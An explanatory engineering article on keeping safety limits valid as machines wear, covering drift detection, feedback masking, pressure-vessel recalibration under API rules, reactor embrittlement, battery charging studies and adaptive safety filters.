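Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, measured how slowly an error must grow to avoid triggering an alarm. The experiment used four simulated robots, each with a learned controller and a separate neural network that predicted the next sensor readings. Several detectors monitored the squared difference between the predicted and actual readings. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the first 300 were the normal baseline. Hong then added a steadily growing error to the velocity readings, increasing it by a fixed amount at each step. The experiment therefore tested sensor drift rather than wear in the robots themselves.

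All the detectors showed a sharp threshold, below which they almost never noticed the drift and above which they almost always did. The position of the threshold depended on the robot and the detector's settings. For the main detector, which smooths the prediction error and compares it with the baseline, the ranges were as follows, in the simulation's own units:

| Robot | Threshold, error added per step | Total error after 700 steps at that rate |
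|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.2–2.8 |
| Hopper, with one leg | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4 |
| Walker2d, with two legs | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.2–2.1 |
| Ant, with four legs | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |

More accurate predictions did not make the drift easier to detect. Larger networks predicted better, but the thresholds barely changed. The Hopper had the smallest prediction errors of the four robots but the highest threshold.

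These thresholds probably depend on the length of the run. If the accumulated error triggers the alarm, a drift at half the threshold rate would trigger it after 1,400 steps instead of 700. A warehouse vehicle works for years, so a slow drift should eventually become large enough to notice, as long as the monitor still compares it with the original baseline.

A monitor that updates its own baseline may never detect slow wear. Suppose a vehicle's brakes lose 0.1 percent of their original force every day, and the monitor raises an alarm when braking force falls 3 percent below the average of the previous 30 days. That average roughly equals the force 15 days earlier, so the difference stays near 1.5 percent of the original force. This is too small to trigger the alarm even after a year, when the brakes have lost more than a third of their force. If the baseline were fixed at the force measured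 in the commissioning test, the alarm would sound after 30 days.

A fixed baseline produces more needless alarms, because harmless changes accumulate too. For example, a damp winter floor that lengthens every stop can trigger the CUSUM test even if the brakes are healthy. Somebody then has to check that the brakes are sound before setting a new baseline. An owner can also keep an updating baseline for sudden faults alongside a fixed one for slow wear.

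Needless alarms were common in Hong's experiment despite its fixed baseline. On the Walker2d, the detectors raised an alarm in 12 to 44 percent of runs with almost no drift. Hong also tried CUSUM, which raised an alarm in more than 95 percent of runs without drift, because the network's prediction errors were unsteady even in a healthy robot. An owner should therefore try such a test on a healthy machine before relying on its alarms.

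### Periodic errors and early failure

Hong also tested an error that rose and fell in a regular wave, repeating every 100 steps. None of the detectors flagged it on any robot, even at the largest size of 0.5. Hong attributes this to the positive and negative parts of the wave cancelling out, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors used squared errors, which don't cancel.

Part of the contrast with steady drift comes from how Hong scaled the two. At a setting of 0.01, the steadily growing error reaches 7 by the end of the run, while the wave never exceeds 0.01. But size alone does not explain the contrast, because at a setting of 0.5 the wave was larger than the total error that the most sensitive detectors noticed on the Ant and the HalfCheetah.

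Real sensors can have periodic errors, for instance when a reading varies with the building's temperature. If a vehicle's laser scanner overstates distances by half a metre every afternoon and understates them by the same amount every night, its average error is zero, but the vehicle can still hit somebody in the afternoon.

The Hopper often fell before any detector could respond. When the error grew by 0.05 per step, the robot fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data, and none raised an alarm. The Hopper is an extreme case, since it fell in about half of all runs even with almost no drift. The more stable HalfCheetah and Ant did not fail in this way. Hong recommends external monitoring for fragile machines, which adds equipment and staff costs.

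### How feedback hides a loss

Suppose a chemical reactor should stay at 80 degrees and normally produces 40 kilowatts of heat. A controller opens a cooling valve further whenever the reactor is too warm and closes it a little whenever it is too cool. The temperature settles when the cooling equals the heat, which happens at

valve opening = heat produced / cooling capacity

With a capacity of 100 kilowatts, the valve is 40 percent open. Deposits then build up in the cooler and reduce its capacity, but the controller simply opens the valve further. The plant's safety rule allows the reaction to produce up to 70 kilowatts:

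| Cooling capacity | Valve opening at 40 kW | Temperature at 40 kW | At the permitted 70 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 40% | 80 degrees | Valve 70% open |
| 80 kW | 50% | 80 degrees | Valve 88% open |
| 70 kW | 57% | 80 degrees | Valve fully open |
| 60 kW | 67% | 80 degrees | 10 kW too little cooling |
| 40 kW | 100% | 80 degrees | 30 kW too little cooling |

The rule becomes unsafe when the capacity drops below 70 kilowatts, but at the normal load the temperature stays at 80 degrees until the capacity drops below 40. Between those two values, the reactor works normally on ordinary days but overheats when somebody uses the full permitted load. At that load, if the reactor contains 1,000 kilograms of water and the capacity is 60 kilowatts, the temperature rises by a degree about every 7 minutes.

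One example of this kind of masking is a simulation by Baldo and colleagues, in which the tracking error barely changed while the control effort rose. A learned controller can hide wear in the same way. The policies that Zhang and colleagues trained with health estimates shifted effort away from weak joints, so a supervisor who watched only how well the robots walked could miss much of the wear.

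Recording the valve opening is an easy way to detect wear if the heat load is steady. If the load varies, a valve that is 57 percent open could indicate either a worn cooler with a capacity of 70 kilowatts or a healthy one removing 57 kilowatts.

### Deliberate test actions

A test action reveals masked wear by making the machine do something that normal operation doesn't require. In the reactor, an operator could briefly open the cooling valve fully and measure how long the temperature takes to fall by one degree. A healthy cooler has 60 kilowatts of spare capacity, so the fall takes about 70 seconds. If the cooler's total capacity has dropped to 60 kilowatts, only 20 are spare, and the same fall takes 210 seconds. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high doesn't affect the result, because the test uses only the change in temperature.

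The test measures the reactor's cooling capacity without pushing the reactor towards a dangerous temperature. Similarly, a technician can test a vehicle's brakes in an empty aisle. Neither test has to approach the true limit, because each measures a number in the safety rule and the rest of the calculation stays the same. This works only if the rule includes the right quantities, since a brake test, for example, would not reveal a cracked axle.

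Testing can considerably disrupt normal operation. The reactor leaves its best temperature for a few minutes, and the vehicle stops carrying pallets. Testing can also cause wear. Suppose the earlier vehicle's daily loss of 0.1 percent comes from its one hard stop from full speed, and that the loss is proportional to the energy the brakes absorb. Adding three tests from full speed each day would raise the loss to 0.4 percent a day, so a remaining margin of 5.5 percent would last about 14 days instead of 55.

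A test stop from half speed uses a quarter of the energy of one from full speed, so three such tests daily raise the loss only to 0.175 percent a day, and the margin lasts 31 days. With one such test daily, the margin would last 44 days. But a test from half speed may miss a brake that weakens only when it gets hot.

Maass describes the same trade-off for a body that has to try each activity to find out how much wear it causes. In his model, the value of sensing is the value of knowing which activity suits the body, minus the output lost while trying the activities. A policy that doesn't retain the results still loses that output but has no basis for comparing the activities.

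### When the sensor itself drifts

According to the trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, the Swedish research institute RISE tested whether AI agents, which are programs built on AI models, could monitor a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill, diagnose faults and request actions within set limits. During the test, a moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings. None of the models tested identified the fault, and no alarm sounded even though the simulated timber was damaged.

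Elektroniktidningen doesn't name the models, give the number of runs, or list the other measurements the agents could use. The test therefore shows that such a failure can occur but not how often, and it is weak evidence about AI models in general.

Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told the magazine that an agent is only as good as the information its tools provide. A single sensor may not provide enough. If it shows 18 percent moisture, the timber may contain 18 percent, or it may contain 12 percent while the sensor reads 6 points too high. The controller can't tell which is true from that reading alone. If the sensor reads too high and the controller trusts it, the controller will keep drying timber that is already dry.

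RISE is working on adding descriptions to industrial data, such as what a sensor measures, where it is, its unit and which values are plausible. With these, an agent could tell that a temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a timber kiln but may indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. The descriptions would not reveal a drift from 12 to 18 percent moisture if both values are plausible. The kiln test is part of OTTO, a project on connecting industrial control systems safely to modern IT. *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), the project record from the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova, lists funding until April 2029 and plans for pilots in real production.

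Redundant sensors can reveal false readings if they fail independently. If two moisture sensors disagree by 6 points, something is wrong, but the controller can't tell which sensor to trust. With three, it can follow the two that agree. However, the owner has to buy and calibrate all three, and if each fails once in ten years on average, one will need attention about every three years and four months. Sensors of the same type in the same kiln may also drift together, for example because the same deposits build up on all of them, and they will then agree on a false value.

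A sensor that works on a different principle is less likely to share the fault. *New Technology for Smarter Timber Drying*, from the Swedish engineering academy IVA, describes infrared imaging as a way to monitor timber as it dries, because sawmills often control their kilns with limited information about the timber's actual moisture. In RISE's *Measurement of wood moisture content in a continuous timber kiln*, researchers fitted a thermal camera to a working kiln to do this. The project took three years and involved a sawmill company, a university, a camera specialist and IKEA, so a sensor of this kind can cost far more than another of the old type.

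A sawmill can also check any moisture sensor with an oven and a scale. If a piece of timber weighs 112 grams before it dries completely in the oven and 100 grams afterwards, it contained 12 grams of water, or 12 percent of its dry weight. The check takes hours and uses up the sample, so it is practical for only a few boards from each load.

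## How is a new limit calculated from the machine's condition?

Engineers calculate a new limit by putting the machine's measured condition into the formula that gave the old one. They then subtract an allowance for measurement error and for the wear that will occur before the next measurement. Inspectors of pressure equipment have worked this way for decades, with formulas simple enough to work out by hand. The new limit is only as accurate as the estimate of the machine's condition. In a simulation of battery charging, a controller that relied on noisy estimates of the battery's condition wore the battery out faster than a fixed rule that ignored its condition.

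### From wall thickness to pressure

A cylindrical vessel, like a pipe, can hold less pressure as its wall gets thinner. If the wall is thin compared with the diameter, the highest allowable pressure is

P = 2·S·E·t / D

Here t is the wall thickness, D is the diameter and S is the allowable stress, the highest stress the design code permits in that steel. E is the joint efficiency, a number up to 1 that accounts for weaknesses at the welds. Design codes use a slightly more cautious version of the formula that corrects for wall thickness.

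Suppose S is 138 megapascals (MPa), E is 1 and D is 500 millimetres. A new wall of 10 millimetres gives a limit of 5.5 MPa, or about 55 bar. When corrosion has thinned the wall to 8 millimetres, the limit should be 4.4 MPa. If the owner keeps the old limit, the stress in the wall can reach 172 MPa, a quarter more than the code allows.

The vessel probably wouldn't burst at that stress, because S already includes a margin. The 2006 edition of the American Petroleum Institute's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Code*, which covers vessels already in service, refers to allowable stresses with a design factor of 3.5. If that factor applies to the steel's breaking strength, the outdated pressure limit reduces the factor to 2.8. The vessel still works, but it has lost part of a margin that also has to cover hidden flaws and unexpected loads.

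Corrosion is rarely even, so an inspector has to decide which thickness to put into the formula. According to TWI's *Pressure Vessel Corrosion Damage Assessment* (2005), engineers following early procedures for corroded equipment ran the design formula in reverse. They took the thickness at the bottom of a corroded patch and calculated the pressure as if the whole wall were that thin.

API allows inspectors to average the thickness over a limited length of a large corroded area. For a vessel 500 millimetres across, that length is 250 millimetres. Suppose five evenly spaced readings along it are 8.0, 7.6, 6.4, 7.6 and 8.0 millimetres. The lowest reading gives a limit of 3.5 MPa, while the average of 7.5 millimetres gives 4.2 MPa. The thicker metal on either side supports a short thin patch, so the average can be reasonable, but only if the inspector has found the thinnest part. API also lets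 inspectors ignore scattered pits if the metal beneath each is more than half the required thickness and the pits aren't too large or close together.

### Remaining life and the next inspection

A limit of 4.4 MPa is right only on the day of the measurement, because the wall continues to corrode. Inspectors estimate how long the vessel can stay in service with

remaining life = (present thickness − minimum thickness) / corrosion rate

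Suppose the vessel's wall has thinned by 2 millimetres in 20 years, or 0.1 millimetres a year, and is now 8 millimetres thick. If the owner needs a pressure of 3.9 MPa, which requires a wall of 7 millimetres, the remaining life is (8 − 7) / 0.1, or ten years.

API normally requires the next internal inspection, or an equivalent one from outside while the vessel is running, within half the remaining life or ten years, whichever is shorter. In this case, half the remaining life is five years, so the owner has five years. API has since issued newer editions. SAFTENG's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Frequencies*, a summary by a safety consultancy, reproduces wording that applies the same limits to the interval between thickness measurements.

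The pressure for those five years comes from a reduced thickness:

thickness for the calculation = measured thickness − 2 × corrosion rate × years to the next inspection

This gives 8 − 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 7 millimetres, which allows 3.9 MPa. If the owner inspects again after two years instead of five, the calculation uses 7.6 millimetres and allows 4.2 MPa. The owner can therefore run the vessel at a higher pressure by measuring it more often.

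The factor of 2 in this formula and the rule of half the remaining life are the same precaution. In both cases, the wall reaches its minimum thickness on the inspection date only if it corrodes twice as fast as expected. At the expected rate, it is still half a millimetre above the minimum on that date.

The precaution weakens near the end of a vessel's life. When less than four years remain, API allows an inspection interval equal to the full remaining life, up to two years. A vessel with three years left can therefore run for two before it is inspected, which allows for corrosion at only up to 1.5 times the expected rate. If two years are left, the owner can run the vessel for both, and any corrosion faster than expected will take the wall below its minimum thickness before the next inspection. Owners can also exceed the normal intervals if a formal risk assessment justifies it.

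All of these calculations depend on the corrosion rate, which inspectors can estimate in two ways. The long-term rate is the average yearly loss of thickness between the first and latest measurements, and the short-term rate is the average yearly loss between the last two. Suppose the example vessel's wall was 10 millimetres thick at the start, 8.6 after 16 years and 8.0 after 20. The long-term rate is 0.10 millimetres a year, but the short-term rate is 0.15, which leaves only 6.7 years of remaining life.

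The short-term rate responds sooner to a change in the process but is more sensitive to measurement errors. If each thickness reading has a standard error of 0.1 millimetres, the short-term rate has an error of about 0.035 millimetres a year and the long-term rate 0.007. The remaining life calculated from the short-term rate could then easily be anywhere from 5.4 to 8.7 years. API tells the inspector to compare the two rates and, with a corrosion specialist, choose the one that best reflects current conditions.

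A new vessel has no corrosion history, so its owner can use the rate from similar vessels, experience or published data. If none of these is available, API requires a first measurement after about 1,000 hours (six weeks) of service. At 0.1 millimetres a year, the wall would have lost only about 0.01 millimetres by then, far less than the gauge error in the example. This measurement can therefore reveal severe corrosion but cannot establish an ordinary rate. API requires further measurements until the rate is known.

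Even a well-measured rate may change. Alvarado (2015), in *Effective End of Useful Life Strategies for Pressure Equipment*, warns that predictions from a simple linear rate are often unrealistic, and that feeds, operating practices and conditions change even where the model is good. A factor of 2 allows for some of this uncertainty, but not for differences as large as those between low-silicon and high-silicon steel at Richmond.

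### Steel that becomes brittle

In a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel, neutrons from the core make the steel more brittle without thinning it, so the new limit can't be found by measuring its thickness. Like many steels, it is tough when hot but can crack suddenly when cold, and the neutrons raise the temperature below which this can happen.

Reactor operators therefore follow a pressure-temperature limit curve, which gives the highest permitted pressure at each temperature. The permitted pressure is low when the vessel is cold, so operators must heat it before bringing it to full pressure. As the steel embrittles, engineers move the curve towards higher temperatures. In a simplified example, a new vessel may reach full pressure at 100 degrees. If irradiation raises the steel's transition temperature by 60 degrees, the aged vessel must be at 160 degrees before it may reach full pressure.

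Plants measure the change by keeping samples of the vessel's steel inside the reactor and periodically removing some for testing. The samples usually sit closer to the core than the vessel wall does and receive neutrons at a higher rate, so a test today can show how brittle the wall will be years from now. Few other machines contain samples that age faster than the part they represent.

Engineers also need a formula to estimate the change at other doses. A widely used one, which the NRC published in 1988, is

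temperature shift = chemistry factor × f^(0.28 − 0.10·log f)

where the logarithm is to base 10 and f is the neutron dose in units of 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre. The chemistry factor depends on the steel's copper and nickel content. By this formula, embrittlement slows as the dose accumulates. Doubling f from 1 to 2 increases the shift by 19 percent, but doubling it from 5 to 10 adds only 8 percent.

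The NRC's staff have since concluded that this flattening can make the formula underestimate embrittlement at high doses. Engineers add a margin to the predicted shift, but such an error grows with age and makes the limit too permissive in the vessels that have run longest.

### How long can a rule remain valid?

The same reasoning applies to any machine whose capacity declines with use. A rule remains valid as long as

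present capacity − uncertainty − wear rate × time ≥ capacity that the rule assumes

so the validity period is

(present capacity − uncertainty − assumed capacity) / wear rate

For the pressure vessel, the capacity is the wall thickness. API's formula has no separate allowance for uncertainty in thickness, so the doubled corrosion rate has to cover errors in both the thickness and the rate.

The test results in this example are invented. Suppose the owner of the warehouse vehicle wants the safety filter to assume a deceleration of 4.5 metres per second squared instead of the original 5. The vehicle then needs 4.0 metres to stop from full speed instead of 3.6. A technician loads the vehicle fully and makes several hard stops, which average 4.8 metres per second squared. Individual stops scatter by 0.2, as in the earlier example, and each hard stop wears the brakes enough to reduce the deceleration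 by 0.005. The vehicle makes one hard stop on a normal working day.

The uncertainty allowance shrinks as the technician makes more stops. For 95 percent confidence that the true average isn't lower, the allowance is 1.64 × 0.2 divided by the square root of the number of stops. But the tests also wear the brakes, and the average describes their condition halfway through the tests, so the technician must subtract the wear from the second half:

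| Hard stops in the test | Uncertainty allowance | Wear after the midpoint of the test | Validity period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | None |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 25 days |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 34 days |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 36 days |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 34 days |

With a single test stop, the technician can't justify the new rule, even though the measured 4.8 is well above the assumed 4.5. Beyond about 16 stops, the brake wear from additional tests outweighs the certainty they add.

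The calculation covers only random scatter. If the technician tests on a dry floor and the vehicle works on a damp one, all 25 stops overstate the deceleration by a similar amount, and averaging them does not remove the error. The uncertainty allowance then has to include an estimate of that error.

An owner who copies API's precaution against faster wear would test again after 18 days instead of 36. To gain more time, the owner could lower the assumed deceleration to 4.2 m/s². After 16 test stops, the limit would then be valid for 96 days, or 48 with the precaution, but the vehicle would need 4.3 metres to stop instead of 4.0. If the calculated validity period is negative, the owner has to repair the brakes, reduce the speed or lower the assumed deceleration further.

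Recalibrating without the uncertainty allowance can be worse than not recalibrating. Suppose the true deceleration is 4.8 and the filter has long used 4.5, which is safe. The owner now updates that value every week from a single test stop. In about half the weeks the new value will be too low, making the filter needlessly cautious, and in the other half it will be too high. In about one week in six it will be at least 5.0, and a switching filter with no other margin would then let the vehicle hit an obstacle at 1.2 metres per second or more.

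Repeating tests that give unwelcome results makes this worse. If the technician always makes three stops and records only the best result, the recorded value will be about 0.17 too high on average, even though no measurement is falsified.

### A battery that can take less and less

A lithium-ion battery is a good test of health-based limits because it ages quickly and its health is hard to measure. In *Filter-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Battery Fast Charging*, Yuan, Li and Zou (2026) simulated eight ways to charge the same cell throughout its life. Several of them used an estimate of the cell's health.

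During charging, lithium ions move into the graphite of the anode, the negative electrode. If they arrive faster than the graphite can absorb them, some turn into metal on its surface, which is called lithium plating. Plating permanently removes lithium from use, so the cell loses capacity, and in extreme cases the metal can cause an internal short circuit.

The anode overpotential indicates when plating is likely. It is the difference between the voltage at the anode's surface and the voltage at which lithium metal would begin to form there. Plating should not occur while the overpotential is above zero, and the risk increases the further it falls below zero. A charger could reduce the current whenever the overpotential approached zero, but measuring the overpotential requires an extra electrode inside the cell, which is impractical outside a laboratory.

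Yuan and colleagues therefore used the voltage between the cell's terminals as a substitute, since every charger can measure it. They charged a simulated cell repeatedly while holding the overpotential at a small positive value, and recorded the highest terminal voltage in each charge. They stopped when the cell's health, the ratio of its present capacity to its capacity when new, had fallen to 80 percent. This produced a list of cut-off voltages, one for each health value. Given the cell's health, a charger can look up the voltage above which plating becomes a concern.

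The voltage in this list rises as the cell ages, probably because the cell's internal resistance grows, so the same current produces a higher terminal voltage. If 9 amperes flow through 0.060 ohms, the resistance adds 0.54 volts, and if ageing raises the resistance by 10 percent, it adds 0.59 volts. A charger that uses the list therefore permits a higher voltage in an old cell than in a new one, whereas recalibrating a corroded vessel lowers its limit. Yuan and colleagues saw the same upward trend in a laboratory cell, but its construction differed from that of the simulated cell. They say that users must calibrate such a list for their own cell.

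### What happened to the battery's life

In each simulated cycle, the method under test charged the cell from 20 to 80 percent charge, and the cell was then discharged and rested for an hour. The cycle repeated until the cell's health fell to 80 percent. Yuan and colleagues measured lifetime in equivalent full cycles, which is the total charge supplied over the cell's life divided by its capacity when new.

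The fixed rule applied 9 amperes until the terminal voltage reached 4.13 volts, then held that voltage while the current declined. The health-adjusted version applied 8.5 amperes and took its voltage limit from the list. A third simple rule used no health estimate and lowered the current in stages, from 9 amperes to 7 and then 4, as the cell charged. Another method used a small battery model to calculate the highest current that would keep the voltage within the listed limit.

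The remaining four methods used reinforcement learning. Every 20 seconds, the controller received the terminal voltage, the state of charge and a health estimate, and chose a current of up to 10 amperes. In training, it lost reward for being far from the target charge and for exceeding the listed voltage. It could therefore still exceed the listed voltage, but a fixed limit of 4.5 volts always applied.

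To imitate a real health estimate, the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percent to the true value. A cell's health only falls from 100 to 80 percent in this study, so a typical error is about a tenth of the useful range.

One controller used these estimates directly, while the others smoothed them first. The paper calls the smoothing a filter, but it has nothing to do with a safety filter. The simpler of the two smoothing methods is a moving average:

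new estimate = 0.02 × latest reading + 0.98 × previous estimate

If the errors are independent, this reduces their typical size from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. The estimate lags the true value by about 49 readings, which hardly matters for a quantity that changes as slowly as battery health. The second method, a Kalman filter, weighs each reading against a prediction and requires knowing how large the errors usually are.

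| Charging method | Average charging time, minutes | Lifetime, full cycles | Compared with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed current and voltage | 26.2 | 902 | |
| Health-adjusted voltage limit | 24.5 | 873 | −3.2% |
| Current lowered in stages | 26.9 | 1,074 | +19.1% |
| Current calculated from a model | 23.1 | 875 | −3.0% |
| Learned, unsmoothed health estimates | 24.9 | 679 | −24.7% |
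| Learned, moving average | 24.8 | 1,017 | +12.7% |
| Learned, moving average, further penalties | 26.0 | 1,096 | +21.4% |
| Learned, Kalman filter, further penalties | 26.0 | 1,071 | +18.7% |

The health-adjusted voltage limit shortened the cell's life slightly, by 3.2 percent. The higher voltage late in the cell's life let the charger maintain a high current for longer, so charging finished sooner but aged the cell faster. The comparison with the fixed rule is not exact, because this method also used a lower starting current. A lower current should age the cell more slowly, so the voltage adjustment alone probably shortened its life by more than 3.2 percent.

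The list also gives the voltage that went with a safe overpotential under only one pattern of current. A charger that reaches the same voltage with a different current may produce a different overpotential, and recalibrating the voltage alone can't correct for this. The pressure formula doesn't have this problem, since the stress in a wall of known thickness depends directly on the pressure.

Noise in the health estimate did far more damage. The fairest comparison is between the two learned controllers that had the same reward and differed only in the smoothing. Smoothing increased the lifetime by half, from 679 to 1,017 cycles. The best controller, at 21.4 percent above the fixed rule, was also penalised in training for high currents and rapid ageing, so smoothing alone doesn't explain its result.

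Yuan and colleagues think that the noise corrupted the reward during training. The same current might be penalised at one moment and not the next, only because the health estimate, and with it the listed voltage, had changed. The study doesn't separate this effect from the harm that noisy estimates do once the controller is in use. To do so, the researchers would have to train a controller on accurate estimates and then give it noisy ones.

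### How much weight can the battery results bear?

The lifetimes come entirely from simulation. The simulated cell's electrical behaviour is based on laboratory measurements, but Yuan and colleagues say that nobody has independently validated every part of the ageing model or its predictions over a whole lifetime. They also assumed that a cooling system keeps the cell near a constant temperature, but real batteries are particularly prone to plating when cold.

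Results also vary by chance between training runs. Over five runs, the Kalman filter version had an average lifetime of 1,018 cycles, with a standard deviation of 92. That average is about 13 percent better than the fixed rule, less than the 18.7 percent in the table. The gap between 679 and 1,017 cycles is several times larger than the standard deviation, so chance probably doesn't explain it, but the paper doesn't report how much the results with unsmoothed estimates varied between runs.

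By the same measure, the best learned controller performs almost the same as the simple rule that lowered the current in stages. The two differ by 22 cycles and less than a minute of charging time. The staged rule doesn't use a health estimate, so noise in that estimate can't affect it. An owner who doubts their health estimate therefore has a reason to prefer a cautious fixed rule over an adjustable one.

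More noise did not always do more damage after smoothing. When Yuan and colleagues raised the errors to 5 percent, the Kalman filter version averaged 1,129 cycles, more than with 2 percent, though the difference could be due to chance. This may be partly because the filter consistently overestimated the cell's health, by about 0.6 percentage points at 2 percent noise and 1.2 at 5 percent. Overestimating health makes a limit too permissive in most machines, but in this battery it selects the lower voltage limit meant for a younger cell, which is more cautious. An engineer therefore has to work out whether overestimating or underestimating health is dangerous before deciding how to round an estimate.

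Smoothing does not remove a constant bias, because an estimate that is always one percent too high is still one percent too high after averaging. The researchers tested the trained Kalman filter controllers with such a bias, along with errors that persisted from one reading to the next and health updates only once per cycle. The average lifetime fell by little more than 1 percent, so these controllers tolerated a small bias well. This result does not extend to a sensor that drifts by 10 percent, which the researchers did not test.

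The study also measured lifetime rather than accidents. The lowest overpotential in each charge averaged −0.082 volts with the Kalman filter controller and −0.102 volts with the fixed rule. Both values are below zero, so both methods caused plating. Yuan and colleagues accept some plating in exchange for fast charging, and state that their controller is not guaranteed to prevent it.

### Choosing what to limit

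Some limits need less recalibration because they apply to a quantity more closely tied to the harm. Suppose a battery at 25 degrees warms by 10 degrees when it charges at a certain current with normal cooling. If a blocked duct cuts the cooling to 40 percent of normal, the same current eventually warms the battery by 25 degrees, to 50. A limit on the current becomes outdated as the cooling gets worse, but a temperature limit of 45 degrees still protects the battery, even if nobody knows the duct is blocked.

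In *Repair-before-veto control for safe lithium-ion fast charging*, Wang (2026) simulated charging a lithium-ion cell under nine combinations of air temperature and cooling performance. Fixed charging currents, including ones adjusted for the air temperature, overheated the cell in five of the nine. A controller that adjusted the current to the measured temperature, voltage and overpotential kept the cell below 45 degrees in all nine, and charged it 37.9 percent faster than the fastest fixed current that was safe in all nine.

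The comparison favours the adaptive controller because Wang assumed that it could measure the overpotential, which Yuan and colleagues consider impractical in commercial batteries. A temperature limit also depends on a working thermometer, and 45 degrees may become too high if ageing makes the cell more sensitive to heat. But a temperature limit does not have to be updated as the cooling system ages. Other methods update the limit while the machine is running.

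### Slowing the wear

An owner can also make a limit last longer by reducing the wear rate. A health-aware controller considers the equipment's condition and expected wear when it decides how to run the machine. *Learning-based Health Aware Model Predictive Control* (Ngowi and Jäschke, 2026) describes a controller that maximises an oil well's production while limiting erosion of the valve that controls the flow. Erosion takes months or years, so the controller has to plan far ahead, which requires a great deal of computation. Ngowi and Jäschke trained a neural network to estimate the long-term consequences in advance. The controller performed well for some initial levels of erosion, but they don't claim that it does so for every level.

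Similarly, the learned battery controller charged quickly while the cell was new and more slowly as it aged, although nobody had programmed it to. Under the fixed rule, charging became quicker with age because the worn cell held less charge and reached its voltage limit sooner.

A learned controller can reduce wear while controlling only part of what the machine does. Kwon, Park and Kim (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a hydroelectric plant that stores energy by pumping water uphill. A conventional controller moved the vanes that regulate the water flow and kept the plant's average power at the promised level. A learned controller adjusted only the pump's speed, within a fixed range that the conventional controller could compensate for. This reduced a degradation index by up to about 56 percent compared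 with running the pump at a fixed speed.

The index combines power changes, vane movements and efficiency losses, all of which can contribute to wear. Kwon and colleagues did not measure or simulate wear on any part, so a 56 percent lower index doesn't mean the pump will last 56 percent longer or that its owner can inspect it less often. To extend a validity period, the owner would need measurements of how fast the parts wear under the new controller.

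A change of controller can also shorten a validity period, because the old wear rate reflects how the old controller ran the machine. API requires owners to set new inspection intervals when a vessel's contents, pressure or temperature range changes, and an owner could treat a retrained controller the same way. If the warehouse vehicle's new controller makes two hard stops a day instead of one, the 36 days from the brake test become 18, even though the brakes and the safety rule have not changed.

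## Can a safety filter update its own limits?

A safety filter can estimate quantities such as braking force while a machine runs, and adjust its rule to match. In simulations, this has recovered much of the performance lost under a fixed, cautious rule. But the proofs behind several recent filters of this kind assume that the unknown quantity never changes. Wear violates that assumption, and this is dangerous because it leaves the machine with less capacity than earlier measurements indicated.

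### One rule for the machine's whole life

A robust filter never updates its numbers. It uses the worst values engineers expect over the machine's life, so even on its first day, the warehouse vehicle must keep the distance it would need with worn brakes.

The cost grows quickly when several quantities are uncertain, because the worst cases multiply:

| Worst cases included | Braking distance from 6 m/s | Highest speed with 4 metres to stop |
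|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 m | 6.3 m/s |
| Brakes a fifth weaker | 4.5 m | 5.7 m/s |
| Also a load of 1,250 kg | 5.6 m | 5.1 m/s |
| Also a damp floor that removes another fifth of the braking | 7.0 m | 4.5 m/s |

The vehicle would have to pass the blind corner at 4.5 metres per second every day, even though worn brakes, a heavy load and a damp floor might coincide on only a few days a year.

Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, describes a second drawback. If the assumed range is wide enough, the filter may find no action that it can certify as safe, even though one exists. For example, a pallet might fall into the aisle 5 metres ahead of the vehicle. With new brakes, an ordinary load and a dry floor, the vehicle can stop in 3.6 metres, but the filter calculates a stopping distance of 7.0 metres and cannot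 certify any action as safe.

In return, a robust filter needs no measurements, so a noisy sensor or a bad estimate of the brakes can't affect its limits. It also doesn't matter how fast the brakes weaken, as long as they never become weaker than the assumed worst case.

### Choosing among filters computed in advance

Engineers can also prepare many filters beforehand and let the machine select the right one. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues did this in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) for a simulated robot that can see obstacles only at close range, so its safety rule changes whenever a new obstacle comes into view. They could not prepare a filter for every arrangement of obstacles, because a visible area of 20 by 20 squares, any of which may contain an obstacle, has 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

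Instead, they computed one filter per square, each avoiding an obstacle in that square alone. When the robot detects obstacles in several squares, a program combines the matching filters. It first keeps only the actions they all allow. This can leave dead ends, such as a position where one filter allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The program removes these positions and every action that could lead to them, and repeats this until each remaining position has at least one safe action.

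On a personal computer, the preparation took about 3 minutes with the coarsest grid and 19 minutes with the finest. Combining the filters took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, which was up to five times faster than computing a new filter from scratch. But the simulated robot moved in steps of 0.1 seconds. A real robot at that pace would have to slow down or keep using the old filter whenever a new one took several seconds.

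In this work, the known obstacles change but the robot always responds to commands in the same way. Brake wear would make the filters for all the squares wrong at once. An owner could still prepare a complete set of filters for each of eleven levels of wear, from a deceleration of 5.0 to 4.0 metres per second squared in steps of 0.1, which would take about three and a half hours at 19 minutes per set. If the brakes could be relied on for 4.67, the vehicle would use the set for 4.6, but it is difficult to establish what deceleration the brakes can be relied on for.

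### Estimating how a train responds

An adaptive filter estimates such a number itself. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the idea with a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. A learned controller commands an acceleration u, which is negative for braking, and the train responds with

actual acceleration = θu + φ

Here θ describes how strongly the train responds to commands, and φ is a constant extra acceleration, such as the pull of a slight downhill slope. Both are unknown, so the filter works with bounds on them. If B is the strongest braking command, then

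guaranteed braking = lowest possible θ × B − highest possible φ

Before each command takes effect, the filter calculates where the train would stop if it followed the command for one control cycle and then braked fully. It uses the highest possible acceleration and the guaranteed braking rate. If the train could pass the point where it must stop, the filter overrides the command, for example by braking fully.

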